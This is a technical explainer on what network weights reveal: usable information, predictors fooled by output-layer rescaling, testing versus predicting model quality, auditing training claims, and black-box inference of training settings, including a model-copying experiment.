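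## How much do weights reveal in practice, and can the signals mislead?

A network's weights determine its accuracy on a fixed data source. A prediction score measures only how well one kind of predictor recovered that accuracy from the weights of one population of networks.

### Information that a predictor can use

Predictors often miss information that the weights contain. For example, the boosted trees of Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy better from 56 statistics computed from the weights than from the 4,970 weights themselves. Classical information theory can't capture this difference, because under its data processing inequality no computation on the weights can add information about accuracy.

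*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that takes the reader's computational limits into account. One of its examples is an intercepted, encrypted message. The message contains the sender's plans in the classical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't.

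Let X be the input, here a network's weights, and let Y be the property to predict. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear models. Each predictor f returns a probability distribution over Y, written f[x] if it receives x and f[∅] if it receives nothing. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)], taken over all f in V

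H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half the networks in a zoo were trained with Adam and half with SGD. Without the weights, the best prediction is 50% for each, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best predictor in V always gives the true optimizer a probability of 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

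Usable information reduces to R² times the variance of Y when V contains linear models that predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. Computing the statistics first can therefore raise the usable information, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

A predictor's score is only a lower bound on how much information the weights contain, because another predictor from the same family, or from a larger family that includes it, may do better. For example, Heo and colleagues report that the linear probes of ProbeX scored close to chance on some layers where their own method still worked. Those layers therefore contained information that the probes failed to extract.

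The bound also applies only to the population tested, because the average in the definition is taken over that population. For example, the training epoch was almost perfectly predictable among networks with identical settings but barely predictable once the settings varied. Small populations also add uncertainty. Xu and colleagues bound the error of estimating usable information from N examples, and one term of their error bound shrinks as 1/√N. This term is about nine times as large for a phase-transition zoo with 192 training runs as for 15,000 networks. The other term grows with the richness of V, so a flexible meta-model needs more networks before its score is reliable.

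Usable information also gives a clearer way to ask whether weights add anything to the training recipe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the information usable beyond what another variable provides. With the data and seed fixed, the hyperparameters determine the weights, so the weights add no Shannon information. They still add usable information for boosted trees. On the Small CNN Zoo, adding the raw weights to the hyperparameters raised the trees' R² by 0.043 to 0.072, depending on the dataset.

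### Changing the signal without changing the predictions

Some signals result from good training but don't affect what the network predicts. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a largest output bias above 0.1 distinguished the networks that worked from those that failed. Adding 0.2 to every output bias can push a failed network over that threshold. This raises all the class scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same. The class probabilities don't change either, because each is proportional to e^score and the common factor e^0.2 cancels.

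As with doubling, multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by 3 preserves every prediction but makes the network more confident. Here are both changes for an invented classifier with three classes, with its probabilities for one image whose original scores are 2, 1 and 0:

| Version | Output biases | Largest bias | Bias range | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.02, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
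| 0.2 added to each bias | 0.18, 0.21, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Output layer tripled | −0.06, 0.03, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% |

Predictors differ in which of these changes can affect them:

| Predictor's input | Adding 0.2 to each output bias | Tripling the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest output bias | affected | affected |
| Range of the output biases | immune | affected |
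| Per-layer weight statistics | can be affected | can be affected |
| All weights, with neuron symmetry built in | can be affected | can be affected |
| Raw scores for learned probes | can be affected | can be affected |
| Class probabilities for learned probes | immune | can be affected |
| Only the predicted classes for probes | immune | immune |

Built-in symmetry doesn't help here because it doesn't cover the output layer. Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee for their scaling-symmetric meta-model, but only for changes to hidden neurons that leave the output layer fixed. The meta-model that kept its score in the rescaling experiment therefore has no guarantee against either change.

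Neither affects Heo and colleagues' method, but this is partly because the method ignores much of the network. It uses one layer's weight matrix without the biases, and standardising the responses cancels any common scaling factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Replacing a network's biases with random numbers could ruin the network, but the method would return the same answer.

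Whether a predictor should respond to a change in the weights depends on what it predicts. Tripling every parameter in the output layer doesn't change accuracy but does change the average loss, so a predictor of loss that ignored the tripling would be wrong.

Developers do something similar to tripling for good reasons. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all the scores by a constant, and a developer can build that constant into the output layer. A predictor fitted to uncorrected networks might then make wrong predictions about the corrected one.

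A simple defence is to normalize the output layer before computing any features. The first step subtracts the average output bias from every output bias. The second does the same for the weights from each hidden neuron to the outputs, since adding one number to all of them also raises every score equally. The third divides the whole output layer by its norm. Any predictor is then immune to equal shifts in the scores and to rescaling of the output layer, but this discards scale, which may be a real clue to accuracy in an ordinary model zoo.

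The average output bias can reveal the optimizer. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, and the first class is correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the output biases are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. SGD moves the biases in proportion to these gradients, so biases that start at zero keep an average of zero, apart from rounding. Adam's first step is nearly the same size for each bias, up for the first and down for the other two, so the average moves away from zero. A classifier could use this shift to recognise Adam, but subtracting the average from each output bias would remove it without changing any predictions.

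### Choosing a model: predict or test?

Testing a candidate on a few hundred labelled examples is usually the better option. If a network's true accuracy is p, a test on n random examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 examples and an accuracy of 80%, this is 2 percentage points. Comparing two networks on the same examples works better than the separate errors suggest, because both networks get most of the same examples right. Suppose network A has an accuracy of 82% and network B 79%. On 8% of examples only A is right, and on 5% only B is. The standard error of the measured difference is then √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²)/n):

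| Labelled examples | Error for one network at 80%, in points | Error for the difference, in points | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 | over 99% |

The only assumption is that the examples represent the intended task. It doesn't matter who trained the networks or how, and the same labels can be used for every candidate.

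Setting up a meta-model takes far more computation than testing the networks on images. *Interfaces and Modules* trained 1,200 small transformers for 10,560 updates each, about 12.7 million updates in total. Testing all 1,200 on 400 images would take 480,000 single-image runs. Even with one image per update, training the transformers would have required about 26 times as many runs, and real batches are much larger. Training the bigger version of the meta-model, the Universal Weight Encoder, then took another 23 hours on one A10 graphics card.

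The encoder ranked the 12 networks of each unseen architecture by average loss with a mean τ of 0.778, compared with 0.699 for the best graph meta-model. That is a good result for new architectures, but the 12 networks differ only in the amount of training data (four levels) and the learning rate (three levels). If more data always gave a lower loss, someone who knew only the amount of data would order 54 of the 66 pairs correctly and guess the other 12, for an expected τ of 0.82. The main comparison does not include this baseline.

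Predicting from weights makes more sense when there are no labels, or when a suitable zoo already exists and someone wants to screen thousands of candidates before testing a few. Even then, *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs neither weights nor test runs. It ranks models using 1.62 million public evaluation records that cover 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. Its inputs are a model's name, description, size and architecture family, a description of the dataset, and the task and metric. It adds a general score for the model's size and family to a score for how well the model suits the dataset. Training sometimes hides the identity of a model or dataset, so that ModelLens learns to handle unfamiliar ones using their descriptions.

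These are its scores on a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking:

| Test | ModelLens | Ranking by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results for known datasets | 0.868 | −0.021 |
| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 0.059 |
| 375 new models | 0.402 | 0.055 |

Much of the signal comes from other people's test results, so the performance of a new, untested model is hard to predict. Weights could help most with new models, because they are available as soon as the model is. Cai and colleagues didn't try weights, but adding features from running the candidate models on the new dataset raised the average score from 0.369 to 0.609 on eight image benchmarks. The test records are also flawed because they mix results from fine-tuned models with results from models used without fine-tuning.

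### Checking how a developer trained a model

Heo and colleagues cite an estimate that documentation is incomplete or missing for about 23% of the models on Hugging Face. Classifiers can recover the optimizer and other settings from the weights of research networks, so they might be used to fill these gaps or to check what developers say.

Accusing a developer of misreporting how a model was trained requires much lower error rates than guessing how it was trained. Suppose 1,000 developers each state which optimizer they used, and 20 state the wrong one. A check of the weights that is right 95% of the time, for both true and false claims, flags 19 of the 20 false claims. It also flags 49 of the 980 true ones, so 72% of its flags are mistaken. For 90% of flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the check could wrongly flag only about two true claims, a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

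If a check raises no false alarms on n honest networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is at most 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 honest networks without a false alarm, and they have to resemble the networks the check will be used on.

The accuracies reported by Eilertsen and colleagues come from small convolutional networks that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show how well the method works on networks from outside developers. It is unclear whether anyone has measured false-alarm rates on such networks. A classifier trained to distinguish Adam, RMSProp and SGD will also pick one of the three even when the developer used another optimizer.

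Someone making a false claim about how a network was trained could also alter its parameters to match. When batch normalization directly follows a layer, adding the same number to one of the layer's biases and to the matching stored average doesn't change the finished network's output. A developer could use this to make the biases of a network trained with Adam look like those of one trained with SGD. This might not be enough to fool a classifier, since Eilertsen and colleagues' deep classifiers did about as well without biases or stored averages. However, they didn't test their classifiers on deliberately disguised networks.

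Claims about a model's pre-trained origin look easier to check, given how far apart unrelated pre-trained networks lie.

### Inferring training settings without the weights

An outsider can sometimes infer details of a network's training from its outputs alone. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) started this line of work. Its method trains many networks with known settings, feeds them query images, and fits a second model to infer the architecture, the optimizer and facts about the training data from their outputs. It can also optimize the queries to extract more information, much as later probing methods learn their inputs.

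For regularization, algebra can replace a fitted classifier. Wang and Gong estimated such settings in 2018, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, describe an attack of this kind that sets up more linear equations than unknowns and solves them by least squares. Weight decay shows the idea. If training has reached a minimum of L(w) + λ‖w‖², where L is the error on the training data, the gradient there is zero:

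∇L(w) + 2λw = 0

Setting the gradient of the regularized loss to zero gives one equation per weight, with the regularization strength λ as the only unknown. For a single weight with loss L(w) = (w − 3)² and penalty λw², a trained value of w = 2 gives −2 + 4λ = 0, so λ = 0.5. The equations contain the weights and the training data, so someone who sees only the network's outputs would have to reconstruct the weights first. The method also fails if training stopped before the network reached a minimum.

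The 2017 method depended heavily on knowing the training data. Li and colleagues later fitted it to networks trained on cartoons. It identified the settings of other networks trained on cartoons with an average accuracy of about 80%, but this fell to about 40% for networks trained on photos or sketches, about the same as guessing (39.8%).

Their own method, DREAM, uses networks trained on several styles of image. It learns features of the outputs that don't reveal the style, then predicts nine settings from them. They tested it on seven collections of 1,000 networks, each trained on a style or digit dataset that DREAM had not seen. These are its lowest and highest accuracies across the seven for four of the settings:

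| Setting | Guessing | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (yes or no) | 50% | 60% | 91% |
| Activation function | 25% | 38% | 51% |
| Optimizer | 33% | 38% | 47% |
| Batch size | 33% | 38% | 48% |

DREAM barely recovers the optimizer from a network's outputs. Eilertsen and colleagues did much better from weights, but the comparison is unfair to DREAM because their test networks were trained on the same five datasets as the networks used for fitting. A fair comparison would use the same networks for both methods and hold out a dataset.

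Inferences this weak can still help an attacker, even though they couldn't support an accusation. Li and colleagues tried to copy an MNIST classifier that was 86% accurate by querying it. The copy reached 46% accuracy with a random architecture, 63% with the architecture DREAM inferred, and 68% with the true one.
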